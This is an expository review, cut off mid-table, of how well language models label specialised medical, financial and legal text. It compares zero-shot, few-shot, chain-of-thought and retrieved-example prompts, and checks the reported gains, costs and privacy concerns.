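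Each prompt told the model to act as an expert in the field, gave the whole guideline and the item, and asked for the label alone. Of the six models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash were ordinary chat models. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were reasoning models, which produce a long chain of working before they answer. GPT-3.5 was tested only in an earlier version of the study, *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The table gives accuracy in per cent. The GPT-3.5 column is only roughly comparable with the rest, partly because the earlier version of REFinD had 29 relations.

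| Dataset | Possible labels | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | GPT-4o | Best ordinary model | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFinD | 22 | 47.4 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 71.5 | 73.0 |
| FOMC | 3 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 71.5 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| CODA-19 | 5 | 64.4 | 74.0 | 79.5 | 82.0 | 84.5 |
| CUAD | 32 | 71.8 | 84.5 | 86.5 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| FoDS | 7 | 37.1 | 44.5 | 47.0 | 46.5 | 46.5 |

GPT-4o mislabelled almost a third of the FOMC sentences, even with the full guideline and only three labels to choose from. In the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 averaged 56.7% over six datasets and GPT-4o averaged 67.8%. Both models had the same guidelines, so some of GPT-3.5's errors came from weaker knowledge or a weaker ability to read and apply rules.

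Results on the two legal datasets suggest that the number of labels matters less than how clearly they differ. All the models did best on CUAD, which has 32 labels, and worst on FoDS, which has seven. Most CUAD labels name a distinct subject, such as insurance or audit rights. The FoDS labels include "rule", "analysis" and "conclusion", and a single paragraph of a judgment can easily state a rule, apply it and draw a conclusion. The FoDS guideline defines each label in one sentence and does not explain how to choose when two fit.

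Tseng and colleagues suspect that the models cannot properly understand specialised guidelines and texts. Their results are compatible with that but do not rule out ambiguity. They compared the models with consensus labels and had no new experts label the same items, so nobody knows how well one expert with the same guideline would have done. The 2024 paper puts the models 32 to 43% behind human experts, a figure that assumes an expert would score 100%. The realistic ceiling is probably lower, as it is on PubMedQA. Under one CODA-19 rule, annotators choose "other" when they are unsure, so some gold labels may depend on what an annotator did not know.

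The study has other limits. With 200 items, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about six points either way. The prompts contained no labelled examples, and Tseng and colleagues did little to optimise the wording. Newer models have replaced all six models tested.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Tseng and colleagues tested whether more thinking helps a model apply the facts and rules it has, by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt (chain-of-thought prompting). This lowered accuracy in 15 of 20 comparisons (four ordinary models on five datasets), by 0.4 to 1.7 points on average, depending on the model. Most of these changes are too small to mean much individually. In the 2024 study the same method had raised GPT-4o's average by about a point, so the safest conclusion is that it made little difference. In 2025, taking a majority vote over five separate chains of reasoning raised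 GPT-4o's average by 0.7 points, while having the model review and revise its own answer lowered it by 1.4.

The reasoning models did slightly better, but only two of the 20 comparisons were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and one would be expected to pass by chance alone. Both were for Claude 3.7 Sonnet against the best ordinary model with a step-by-step prompt. Tseng and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong. However, 200 items are too few to detect a modest gain reliably, and comparing each reasoning model with the best of four others makes a significant gain harder to find.

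A much larger study, *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), found more consistent harm from step-by-step prompts. It tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages, and the prompts lowered the average score of 82 models (86.3%). A late version of GPT-3.5 Turbo fell 3.7 points to 31.6, on a scale that combines accuracy with other measures. Stronger models generally lost less, and the loss grew with the length of the reasoning. A clinical expert who reviewed some of the output noticed cases where a model had treated a past condition as current. Reasoning that led to wrong answers also contained more numbers and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to misread such details.

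Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that more reasoning helped on all three datasets when the prompt included guidelines. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high increased its F1 by 4 to 7 points. This conflicts only partly with Tseng and colleagues' results, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the best ordinary model by 2.5 to 5.5 points on three of their five datasets. Kim and colleagues saw a weaker benefit without guidelines, perhaps because reasoning helps a model apply a rule but not discover one. They also compared settings or variants built for reasoning, whereas Wu and colleagues' main result concerns an instruction added to the prompt.

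### Discussion among models

Human annotators often settle disagreements by talking them through. Tseng and colleagues imitated this with groups of three models:

1. Each model labels the item and gives its reasoning.
2. If the labels differ, each model receives the others' labels and reasoning, and labels the item again.
3. After two rounds at most, a majority vote settles any remaining disagreement.

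Accuracy rose with each round on all five datasets, and discussion did better than a simple vote on the first labels. Accuracy still fell short of the maximum Tseng and colleagues considered possible, the share of items on which at least one model started with the right label. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, even when it was wrong and another model had given the right answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more readily, but sometimes changed correct labels to wrong ones. In the 2024 study, which used older models, discussion did not beat the best single model.

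Agreement among the three models after a discussion is weak evidence that a label is correct. They reached almost complete agreement on every dataset, including FoDS, where none of them had scored above 47% alone. Models that all lack the same labelling convention can easily agree on the same wrong answer.

### Items on which the experts disagree

Financial PhraseBank's annotators disagreed mostly over whether a sentence was positive or neutral, a choice on which they agreed only 75.2% of the time. Vamvourellis and Mehta found that GPT-4o had similar trouble, with about three quarters of its errors confusing positive with neutral. It confused positive with negative in only 0.2% of sentences. Models trained for finance also did better on clearer sentences. In *Can News Predict the Market?*, FinBERT's accuracy rose from 89.0% to 94.7% after the removal of sentences on which fewer than 75% of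 annotators had agreed.

Ambiguity does not explain all the errors. If a model were guessing on borderline sentences, its errors should go in both directions. The reasoning model o3-mini labelled neutral sentences positive far more often than the reverse (25.3% of all sentences against 1.3%). Its macro F1 was only 0.797 even on sentences with a unanimous gold label. This suggests that the model and the annotators had different thresholds for good news. In one case, o3-mini took a company's presence in a few US towns as a sign of growth, but the annotators did not. To correct errors like this, the model needs a rule or an example that shows how the experts separated neutral sentences from positive ones.

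Some disagreement among experts also comes from incomplete instructions. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a case study of evaluative language, found that language models do not necessarily resolve the difficulties people have with a task. The researchers struggled to assess the labels because they could not tell which words the annotators had reacted to. They recommend that annotators mark those words and that the guidelines state whether implied opinions count.

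### Preferences for labels, letters and recent examples

The examples in a few-shot prompt can make a model's labels worse as well as better. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that the original GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end, and words that were common in the model's training data. With three positive film reviews followed by one negative review in the prompt, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. In another test, changing only the order of four examples moved its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found similar swings in accuracy from reordering examples in models of different sizes, and that a good order for one model may not work for another.

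Randomly chosen examples are likely to be unbalanced. Only 12.4% of PhraseBank sentences are negative, so about half of random sets of five examples will contain no negative sentence (0.876⁵ ≈ 0.52). This kind of imbalance might also explain part of GPT-3.5's eleven-point drop on PubMedQA with five random examples, since most of the answers in such a prompt are likely to be "yes". A researcher could check this by counting how often the model answered "yes" with and without the examples.

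Zhao and colleagues measured the preference by replacing the item with "N/A". In one prompt with two film reviews, GPT-3 gave this empty item a 61.8% probability of being positive. The correction divides each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" and rescales the results to add up to one:

corrected p(label) ∝ p(label for the item) / p(label for "N/A")

Suppose a review gets 55% for positive and 45% for negative. Dividing gives 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18, or 43% and 57% after rescaling, so the label changes to negative. This correction improved average accuracy by up to 30 points. It suits PhraseBank less well, because it would penalise "neutral", which is a sensible label for an empty sentence. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes later variants, one of which replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts. All these methods use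 the model's probabilities, which gpt-3.5-turbo did not provide when researchers tested it in 2023.

The order of the examples still matters in newer models, but apparently much less. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models, including GPT-5 nano. When the examples were reordered, accuracy had an average standard deviation of about 2 points, almost as much as when different examples were used. About 250 labelled items were enough to find a good order for a dataset, but that order did not carry over to another dataset.

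GPT-3.5 tends to choose certain letters when answering multiple-choice questions. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave gpt-3.5-turbo 1,000 exam questions on which each of the four letters was correct equally often. It chose C 32.3% of the time and D 19.6%. On the full exam, its accuracy was 67.2%, but this rose to 74.2% when they moved every correct answer to C and fell to 60.9% when they moved every one to D. Neither warning the model about the problem nor asking it to reason step by step helped. One remedy is to ask each question four times with the options rotated and combine the answers, which costs four times as much. Nori and colleagues' method of boosting all four letters equally does not remove the preference.

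Letter preference is nevertheless a poor explanation for GPT-3.5's score of about 50% on MedQA. When Zheng and colleagues removed the letters and had the model write out its answer, the preference almost disappeared, but accuracy barely changed (66.7%). If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, the preference changes which questions the model gets wrong but has little effect on how many.

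### What more knowledge can and cannot fix

More knowledge fixes errors caused by missing facts, as the rise in MedQA scores from about 50% to over 90% shows. It does not fix errors caused by the prompt, which need better prompts, or resolve real ambiguity, which needs more opinions or a new definition. It also does not tell a model which labelling convention a dataset follows. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is therefore reasonable for MedQA but unproven for Headline, where the much smaller BERT learned the tags from labelled examples.

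Recent work on written labelling rules suggests that models cannot fill in the conventions by themselves. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, studied transcripts of tutoring sessions, for which two experts had drafted a set of rules and revised it over six months. The researchers gave the first draft to six models and looked for remarks that the models labelled differently. They scored the disagreement on each remark as

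D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

where p is the share of models that chose a given label, and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all six agree and 1 if all six differ. A three-to-three split gives 1 / 2.585, or about 0.39. A high score can indicate a missing rule, but also real ambiguity, and the method overlooks errors that all the models share.

Experts then labelled some of the disputed remarks and explained their choices, and a language model turned the explanations into new rules. With these rules, the models matched 64.9% of the expert labels, compared with 57.8% with the rules the experts had revised themselves. Two automatic methods that rewrote the rules without expert labels did worse than the unrevised first draft. The data come from tutoring, so the figures may not apply to medicine or finance, but the models' labels improved only after experts had decided difficult cases.

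A few arbitrary examples will include the labelling decision an item requires only by luck. The FOMC guideline has separate rules for eight topics, so five random sentences leave out at least three, and a sentence about unemployment does not show how the experts treated the euro area. An example helps most when it involves the same decision as the item, so it makes sense to choose examples by similarity.

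## How to build a prompt from similar expert-labelled examples

Retrieval selects expert-labelled cases that are similar in meaning to the new item, because a program can't directly identify which past cases involved the same labelling decision. It represents each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and finds the cases whose embeddings are closest to the new item's. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label medical and financial text this way, and their appendix gives enough detail to copy most of the method.

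### The procedure

Once experts have labelled the pool, the program takes these steps for each new item:

1. Compute the item's embedding with an encoder, a small language model that turns text into numbers. The program also needs an embedding of every case in the pool, but it can compute those once and store them.
2. Calculate how similar the item's embedding is to each stored one.
3. Keep the k most similar cases and sort them from most to least similar.
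4. Write these cases into the prompt with their expert labels, add the unlabelled item at the end, and send the prompt to GPT-3.5.

Zhang and colleagues set k to five. Their encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, is a general-purpose model that produces a list of 768 numbers for each token and averages the lists to represent the whole text. The pool held only 100 cases when GPT-3.5 began labelling and grew to 200 over five rounds.

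The settings list both 50 "neighbors" and five retrieved examples, with no explanation of how the 50 were narrowed to five. They also give the average length of a PubMedQA item as 20 tokens, which is about right for a question but far too short for an abstract, so the search may have compared only the questions.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, a and b:

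cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of an embedding is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

### A worked example

Suppose the item is "Operating loss narrowed to EUR 1.2 mn from EUR 3.5 mn a year earlier", the pool has four cases and k is two. The embeddings below are invented and have only three numbers each to keep the arithmetic short. The item's embedding is (6, 3, 2), so its length is √(36 + 9 + 4) = 7.

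| Pool case | Expert label | Embedding | Length | Cosine with the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss widened to EUR 5 mn from EUR 3 mn. | negative | (6, 2, 3) | 7 | 48 / (7 × 7) = 0.98 |
| Net loss shrank to EUR 0.4 mn from EUR 2.1 mn. | positive | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 20 / (7 × 3) = 0.95 |
| Orders rose by 12% in the second quarter. | positive | (1, 2, 2) | 3 | 16 / (7 × 3) = 0.76 |
| The company will open an office in Tampere in May. | neutral | (−2, 3, 6) | 7 | 9 / (7 × 7) = 0.18 |

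The 48 in the top row is 6 × 6 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 3. The program keeps the two cases about losses, and the finished prompt looks like this:

> Label the last sentence positive, negative or neutral for an investor.
>
> "Operating loss widened to EUR 5 mn from EUR 3 mn." Label: negative
>
> "Net loss shrank to EUR 0.4 mn from EUR 2.1 mn." Label: positive
>
> "Operating loss narrowed to EUR 1.2 mn from EUR 3.5 mn a year earlier." Label:

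The example closest to the item has the opposite meaning. This can happen with a real encoder too, because the two sentences are nearly identical except for the verb and the amounts. If k were one, the prompt's only example would suggest the wrong label. The second example makes it clear that the experts label a growing loss negative and a shrinking one positive.

### The original tests on GPT-3

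The method comes from a 2021 paper by Liu, Shen and colleagues, *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* They had found that GPT-3's accuracy on short film reviews ranged from 86.9% to 95.8% over five trials that differed only in their randomly chosen examples. In a first test on 100 general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 46% correctly with the ten most similar questions in the prompt and 31% with the ten least similar.

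The table gives the main results as percentages. IMDB is a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative, and the other three are sets of general-knowledge questions. The last column gives the results without GPT-3, when a program reuses the labels or answers of the nearest cases.

| Dataset | Random examples | Similar examples, general encoder | Similar examples, best encoder tried | Nearest cases' labels alone |
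|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 88.0 | 92.0 | 93.4 | 50.2 |
| Natural Questions | 28.6 | 40.0 | 41.6 | 24.0 |
| Web Questions | 41.0 | 47.7 | 50.6 | 23.9 |
| TriviaQA | 59.2 | 57.5 | 62.4 | 26.2 |

Choosing similar examples beat random choice on every dataset with at least one encoder, though on TriviaQA the general encoder did slightly worse than random. The "best encoder" column slightly overstates the benefit, because the best encoder was chosen after the test. GPT-3 also added a lot beyond the similar examples' labels. On IMDB, those labels alone predicted the answer no better than chance, but GPT-3 was right 92% of the time with the same examples in its prompt.

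*Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (Margatina, Schick and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of choosing examples across 15 models and 24 tasks. Similar examples worked better than random ones, a deliberately varied set, or examples that were hard for the model to predict. The models had at most 30 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3.

### Why similar cases help

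Any set of examples shows the model what form the answer should take. Similar examples can also show how the experts labelled cases close to the item, as the two sentences about losses do. Sometimes the examples nearly contain the answer. One of Liu and colleagues' test questions asked which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan were modelled on, and the retrieved examples included almost the same question, with the answer "The Persian style of architecture".

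*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reported evidence that examples can help a model almost as much with random labels as with correct ones, which would weaken the case for paying experts to label the pool. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested six language models, including GPT-3, on prompts with 16 randomly chosen examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points on average. Replacing the example texts with unrelated text usually lowered it further (3 to 16 points). Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. They concluded that examples mainly show what the texts and labels look like, and that the model can already match one to the other.

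Results on individual datasets differed widely from that average. The biggest loss from random labels, nearly 14 points, was on Financial PhraseBank with the model GPT-J. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) repeated the experiment on 17 datasets and found that accuracy fell by an average of about 0.3 points for each percentage point increase in wrong labels. On one hate-speech dataset, it fell by 0.8 points. The tasks where wrong labels made little difference were mainly those where the model did hardly better than guessing even with correct labels.

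Larger models also seem to be influenced more by the labels in the prompt. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label in the prompt, so that positive examples were labelled "negative" and vice versa. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, the predecessor of text-davinci-003, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it mostly followed the reversed labels, while small models hardly changed their answers.

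Later small models do respond to labels, but less completely. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), eight correct examples raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 69.5% to 79.3%. Reversed examples pushed it below the zero-shot score on seven of eight tasks, but never made the model adopt the reversed meaning. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), the model needed many examples before it followed reversed labels on financial sentences from Malo and colleagues' collection. Five examples may therefore be too few to teach a convention that contradicts a label's ordinary meaning, so it would be safer to state such a rule in the instructions as well.

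Correct labels matter more when the examples resemble the item being labelled. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J product and business reviews to label. Random labels did little harm when the examples were also chosen at random, but significant harm when the examples were the item's nearest neighbours. Margatina and colleagues found that random labels on similar examples lowered performance on almost every dataset they checked. Min and colleagues' result therefore doesn't justify filling a retrieval pool with cheap, unreliable labels.

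Retrieved cases also narrow down the possible labels. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) tested commercial models built to choose from a fixed list of labels. On one, Jev, similar examples raised accuracy by 7.7 points over a prompt without examples. But accuracy was only 1.8 points higher than with random texts that had the same labels, so much of the gain came from giving the model a shortlist of likely answers. A shortlist helps less on PhraseBank, which has three possible labels, than on the datasets in these tests, which have many.

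Researchers still disagree about how the model uses the examples in its prompt. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) lists explanations in which the model copies patterns from the prompt, infers which task the examples come from, or does something like a small round of training as it reads.

### How retrieval can mislead

"Profit rose" and "loss rose" have the same verb and a similar subject, but they are opposite news for an investor. An encoder that mostly captures topic and wording will place them close together. This can make the retrieved labels unreliable. In Liu and colleagues' IMDB experiment, the nearest reviews had the right label only half the time. When they used an encoder trained on labelled film reviews, the neighbours' labels alone were right 92.5% of the time. An organisation can run the same check on its own pool before paying for any GPT-3.5 labels, by finding each case's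 nearest neighbours and counting how often their majority label is correct.

A model may copy the label of a very similar example without properly comparing the two texts. When Lyu and colleagues put an exact copy of the item in the prompt with the wrong label, GPT-J gave that label 73.9% of the time, and GPT-NeoX, a larger model, gave it 81.7% of the time. Both models are smaller than GPT-3, so these rates may not apply to GPT-3.5. Training can make copying worse. In *Contrast Matters* (2026), models fine-tuned with only similar examples in their prompts copied labels more blindly than models whose prompts also included contrasting ones.

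If an expert mislabels an example in the pool, retrieval can spread that mistake to every similar item. Bodner replaced 30% of the labels in a pool with wrong ones. Jev lost 3.9 points when the wrong labels were random and 7.0 when they were plausible alternatives to the right ones. Six other models lost 12.6 points on average with the plausible errors, and four of them did worse than with no examples. With 10% plausible errors, Jev lost only 1.8 points and the examples still clearly helped. Real expert errors are more likely to be plausible ones, such as confusing positive with neutral on PhraseBank.

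Bodner also took prompts that each showed three correct examples and either deleted or mislabelled some of them. Deleting examples lowered scores by 13.1 points less on average than mislabelling them, so it is better to leave a doubtful case out of the pool than to keep a label that may be wrong. Repeating the same wrong label lowered scores by 13.2 points more than using several different wrong labels, which is a concern for any pool in which one annotator consistently misread a rule.

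If all the retrieved examples have the same label, the model may ignore the item it is asked to label. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave six small models eight examples with one label, then an item that needed the other. Accuracy was 12% or lower, compared with 51% to 86% when the example labels were balanced. When one of the eight examples had the item's correct label, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 0% to 42%.

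GPT-3.5 Turbo is probably less affected by this. The six models had no training in following instructions, and the effect was much weaker in an instruction-trained Llama model that received its prompts in the usual chat format. The test also used only items for which the shared label was wrong, whereas in practice five neighbours that agree are often right. For some labels the neighbours will nearly always agree. Fewer than 1% of Headline items contain future information about something other than the price, so a random pool of 200 would typically have one or two, with about a one-in-four chance of having none. Almost every prompt for that tag would therefore contain five examples of "no".

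### Choices to settle before labelling

**Pool size.** A larger pool is more likely to contain a close match. When Liu and colleagues enlarged theirs from 1,000 to 70,000 questions, accuracy rose with similar examples but hardly changed with random ones. Expert labels cost too much for pools of that size, so it is important to choose carefully which cases the experts label. Small pools can still work on short texts. On short user requests, Bodner measured a gain of 5.5 points with five cases per label and 6.4 points with 100. On long legal clauses, the gain was only 0.7 points with five and 2.9 with 100.

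Most of these pools had equal numbers of each label, so their results look better than those from an ordinary backlog would. A pool can also go out of date. When Bodner used consumer complaints from 2025 as examples for those from 2026, the gain was close to zero, although a pool from 2023 had added 2.6 points on complaints from 2024.

**The number of examples.** More examples give the model more evidence but make the prompt longer and more expensive. With PubMedQA, each extra example may add a whole abstract. *Dynamic Demonstrations Controller for In-Context Learning* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) found no number that was best everywhere. One model's accuracy at judging whether short phrases were positive or negative was 71.5% with 8 examples per label, 83.1% with 16 and 79.8% with 32. For GPT-3, the best number ranged from 2 to 32 per label, depending on the dataset. These examples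 were chosen at random, so the best number of similar ones may differ. A trial on labelled items would show whether five is a good choice.

Zhang and colleagues retrieved examples with a general encoder, although they expected that one trained on medical or financial tasks might retrieve better ones. Training one would have required more labelled data from those fields, which they were trying to save. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the kind of extra training an encoder gets matters more than whether it gets any. Training the encoder on other film reviews raised GPT-3's accuracy on IMDB from 92.0% to 93.4%, but training it to compare the meanings of sentences lowered accuracy to about 90%. The sentence-comparison training did help on the general-knowledge questions.

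**The order of the examples.** Zhang and colleagues put the most similar example first, which leaves the least similar one next to the item to be labelled. Liu and colleagues tried both orders. Putting the most similar example last was slightly better on Natural Questions (42.8% against 41.6%) but slightly worse on the other two question sets. These differences are small compared with the 13-point gain from choosing similar examples.

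Zhang and colleagues describe no step to balance the labels, so all five examples could have the same label. Bodner found the 20 nearest cases and showed at most three per label. For PhraseBank, an organisation could take the two nearest cases for each of the three labels, so that the prompt always includes every label. However, some examples will then be less similar to the item. The prompt will also no longer show when nearly all the close cases had the same label, which is often good evidence that the item has that label too.

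**Duplicates.** In everyday use, an old case identical to the new item helps if its label is right. In a test, it can inflate the score, because the model can copy the label and will do worse on items with no duplicate. This can easily happen with PhraseBank, since company news is full of stock sentences in which only the figures change. Bodner removed test items whose word-based cosine similarity to a pool text was 0.9 or more. Zhang and colleagues do not mention a similar check. Testing the method on the pool itself also requires preventing the program from retrieving an item as its own example.

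### Sending patient or client text to a provider

A zero-shot prompt sends one person's text to the company that runs the model. A retrieval prompt with five examples may also send the texts of five other people, and an example that resembles many of the items being labelled may be sent hundreds of times. The public datasets in Zhang and colleagues' study did not raise this problem, but clinic letters and client emails would. Before sending such text to an outside provider, an organisation needs a legal basis and normally a contract that limits how the provider may store and use it. Removing names and other identifying details from the pool of examples reduces the risk, though unusual cases can remain recognisable.

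The organisation can run the encoder and the search on its own machines, so that it sends only the chosen examples from the pool to the model's provider. Bodner also tested a way to keep the whole pool private. The provider's model received the item without examples, and a program on the user's side combined its answer with the predictions of small models trained on the pool. With about 100 cases per label, this method was 0.7 points less accurate than retrieval, a difference that could be due to chance.

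## How much similar expert-labelled examples improve the labels

Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's labels with the gold labels under all three kinds of prompt. They published the results only for Headline and MedQA, along with the same figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4. The scores in the table are percentages.

| Dataset | Model | Zero-shot | Five examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
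| Headline | GPT-3 | 70.25 | 72.51 | 75.59 |
| Headline | GPT-3.5 | 73.31 | 76.15 | 79.40 |
| Headline | GPT-4 | 77.20 | 78.34 | 80.13 |
| MedQA | GPT-3 | 42.03 | 44.89 | 51.42 |
| MedQA | GPT-3.5 | 50.82 | 53.57 | 59.45 |
| MedQA | GPT-4 | 78.87 | 81.38 | 82.67 |

Every model did better with five examples than with none, and better still with retrieved ones. The effect of retrieval is the difference between the last two columns. A comparison with the zero-shot column would also include the benefit of showing any examples, which can be large. In *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked the open model Llama 2 13B to label papers by the features of cancer they discuss. About a third of its replies (102) did not address the task when the prompt had no examples, but all of them did when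 it included one fixed example.

Retrieved examples raised GPT-3.5's score by 3.3 points on Headline and 5.9 on MedQA compared with five ordinary examples. They raised GPT-4's score by 1.8 points on Headline and 1.3 on MedQA.

### What the gains were worth

With retrieval, GPT-3.5 still answered four in ten MedQA questions incorrectly. Its zero-shot score was 28 points below GPT-4's, and retrieved examples raised it by 8.6 points, just under a third of that gap.

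Switching to GPT-4 was a better way to improve MedQA labels than retrieving examples for GPT-3.5, even at 2023 prices. Zhang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 cost 20 times as much per token ($0.03 per 1,000 tokens against $0.0015). But a prompt with five retrieved questions is about six times as long as one with only the question to be answered, so zero-shot GPT-4 cost only about 3.3 times as much as GPT-3.5 with retrieval. The average MedQA question has 167 tokens, so 1,000 questions cost roughly $1.50 with GPT-3.5 and retrieval, and $5.00 with zero-shot GPT-4. The extra $3.50 bought about 194 more correct answers. This estimate leaves out the instructions and replies, which are short, and the cost of having experts label a pool of examples.

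The Headline labels remained poor too. A labeller that ignores the headlines can reach a weighted F1 of about 76 or an accuracy of about 83%. Zhang and colleagues call the scores in this comparison "annotation accuracy", although they use F1 for Headline in the rest of the paper. If the scores are F1, GPT-3.5 matched that labeller without retrieval and beat it by about three points with retrieval. If they are accuracy, GPT-3.5 scored below that labeller even with retrieval.

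Zhang and colleagues recommend GPT-3.5 over GPT-4 for Headline because the two models scored within a point of each other with retrieval. Li and colleagues' results weaken this advice. Their GPT-3.5 scores on the gold headlines were within two points of Zhang and colleagues', but their GPT-4 scores were seven to eight points higher, at 84.17 zero-shot and 86.00 with five examples. GPT-4 therefore scored higher in their tests without retrieval than in Zhang and colleagues' tests with it. Li and colleagues used six tags instead of nine, which may account for part of the difference, but using fewer tags would have to make the task much easier for GPT-4 without making it easier for GPT-3.5.

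### Where the MedQA baselines came from

A more serious problem with the MedQA comparison is that Zhang and colleagues' zero-shot and five-example scores for GPT-3.5 match, to two decimal places, those that Nori and colleagues had published earlier in 2023. The GPT-4 scores also match, and Zhang and colleagues credit the earlier paper for those but not for the GPT-3.5 scores.

A new zero-shot run with the same model, prompt and questions might give exactly the same score. A new run with five examples would be much less likely to do so, because Nori and colleagues drew the examples at random for each question, and a different draw would probably change some answers. The most plausible explanation is that Zhang and colleagues copied all four baselines and ran only the retrieval tests themselves. This is an inference from the numbers, and they do not confirm it in their paper.

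The retrieval score of 59.45% may also come from different questions. MedQA's test set has 1,273 questions, so 647 correct answers give 50.82% and 682 give 53.57%. No whole number of correct answers gives 59.45%, because 756 gives 59.39% and 757 gives 59.47%. Zhang and colleagues usually report the average of three runs, but that cannot give 59.45% on these questions either. They may have scored questions from another part of the dataset, or the figure may be a misprint.

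If the baselines are copied, the 5.9-point gain combines the effect of retrieval with every other difference between the two studies, so the true effect of retrieval could be larger or smaller. The models may differ, for example. Nori and colleagues list ChatGPT separately from GPT-3.5, so their GPT-3.5 may not be the gpt-3.5-turbo that Zhang and colleagues used. The Headline baselines do not match Li and colleagues' scores, so there is no sign that those were copied.

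Chance is a smaller concern for GPT-3.5. The 95% margin of error for the difference between two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, each measured on n questions, is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

On 1,273 questions, retrieved examples raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 53.57% to 59.45%, a gain of 5.9 points with a margin of error of 3.8 points. The true gain is therefore probably between about 2 and 10 points. GPT-4 gained 1.3 points with a margin of 3.0, so retrieval may have made no difference. These margins assume that the two sets of answers are independent. If both prompts were tested on the same questions, a question-by-question comparison would be more precise, but it would require the individual answers.

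Zhang and colleagues do not say how large the example pool was in these tests. GPT-3.5 drew on 100 to 200 expert-labelled cases in the rest of their study, but MedQA has 11,450 training questions. A pool of that size would contain much closer matches, so an organisation with 200 labelled cases cannot assume it would see the same gain.

### The effect of retrieval on GPT-4's exam answers

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, combined retrieval with two other techniques in a method called Medprompt. It works as follows:

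1. Compute an embedding for every question in the training set.
2. Have GPT-4 reason through each of these questions and answer it. If the answer matches the gold label, keep the question and the reasoning in the pool. Otherwise, drop the question.
3. For each new question, find the five most similar questions in the pool and put them in the prompt with their reasoning and answers.
4. Have GPT-4 reason through the new question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time.
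5. Take the most common answer.

With Medprompt, GPT-4 answered 90.2% of MedQA questions correctly, compared with 81.4% when it had five random examples and gave its answer directly. Most of this gain came from two techniques other than choosing similar examples. Adding reasoning contributed 3.4 points, and repeating the question with reordered options contributed 2.2.

In another test by Nori and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with five fixed examples, which included reasoning it had written itself, and one attempt per question. Replacing the fixed examples with similar ones and allowing five attempts raised the score to 90.2%. If 2.2 of those 3.3 points came from the repeated attempts, similar examples added about one point. This is only an estimate, because Nori and colleagues warn that each technique's contribution depends on the order in which the techniques are added. The estimate is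 close to the 1.3 points in Zhang and colleagues' results for GPT-4, and both gains are small enough to be due to chance.

The evidence on MedQA suggests that stronger models gain less from retrieval. GPT-3 gained 6.5 points, GPT-3.5 gained 5.9 and GPT-4 gained about one. This is partly because GPT-4 had fewer errors left to correct, but retrieval also removed a smaller share of them. In Zhang and colleagues' results, it removed about 7% of GPT-4's errors, compared with 13% of GPT-3.5's. A similar exam question helps mostly by supplying or suggesting a medical fact, and GPT-4 was more likely to have learned that fact in training.

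Anyone adapting Medprompt for labelling should be careful with its second step, which drops the questions GPT-4 gets wrong. This makes sense for exam questions, because a wrong answer probably means that GPT-4's reasoning was faulty. But when GPT-4 disagrees with an expert's label, the expert may be following a convention that GPT-4 does not know. Those examples are the most useful to show the model, and the second step would remove them.

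### Topics and names in biomedical text

Chen and colleagues tested retrieval on tasks closer to ordinary labelling than an exam is. Their baseline was a single randomly chosen example, the same one for every item. They compared it with the one, two or five training examples most similar to each item. The clearest gain was on LitCovid, a dataset of COVID-19 papers that the labeller assigns to one or more of seven topics. The table shows the macro F1 scores.

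| Model | One fixed example | One similar example | Five similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
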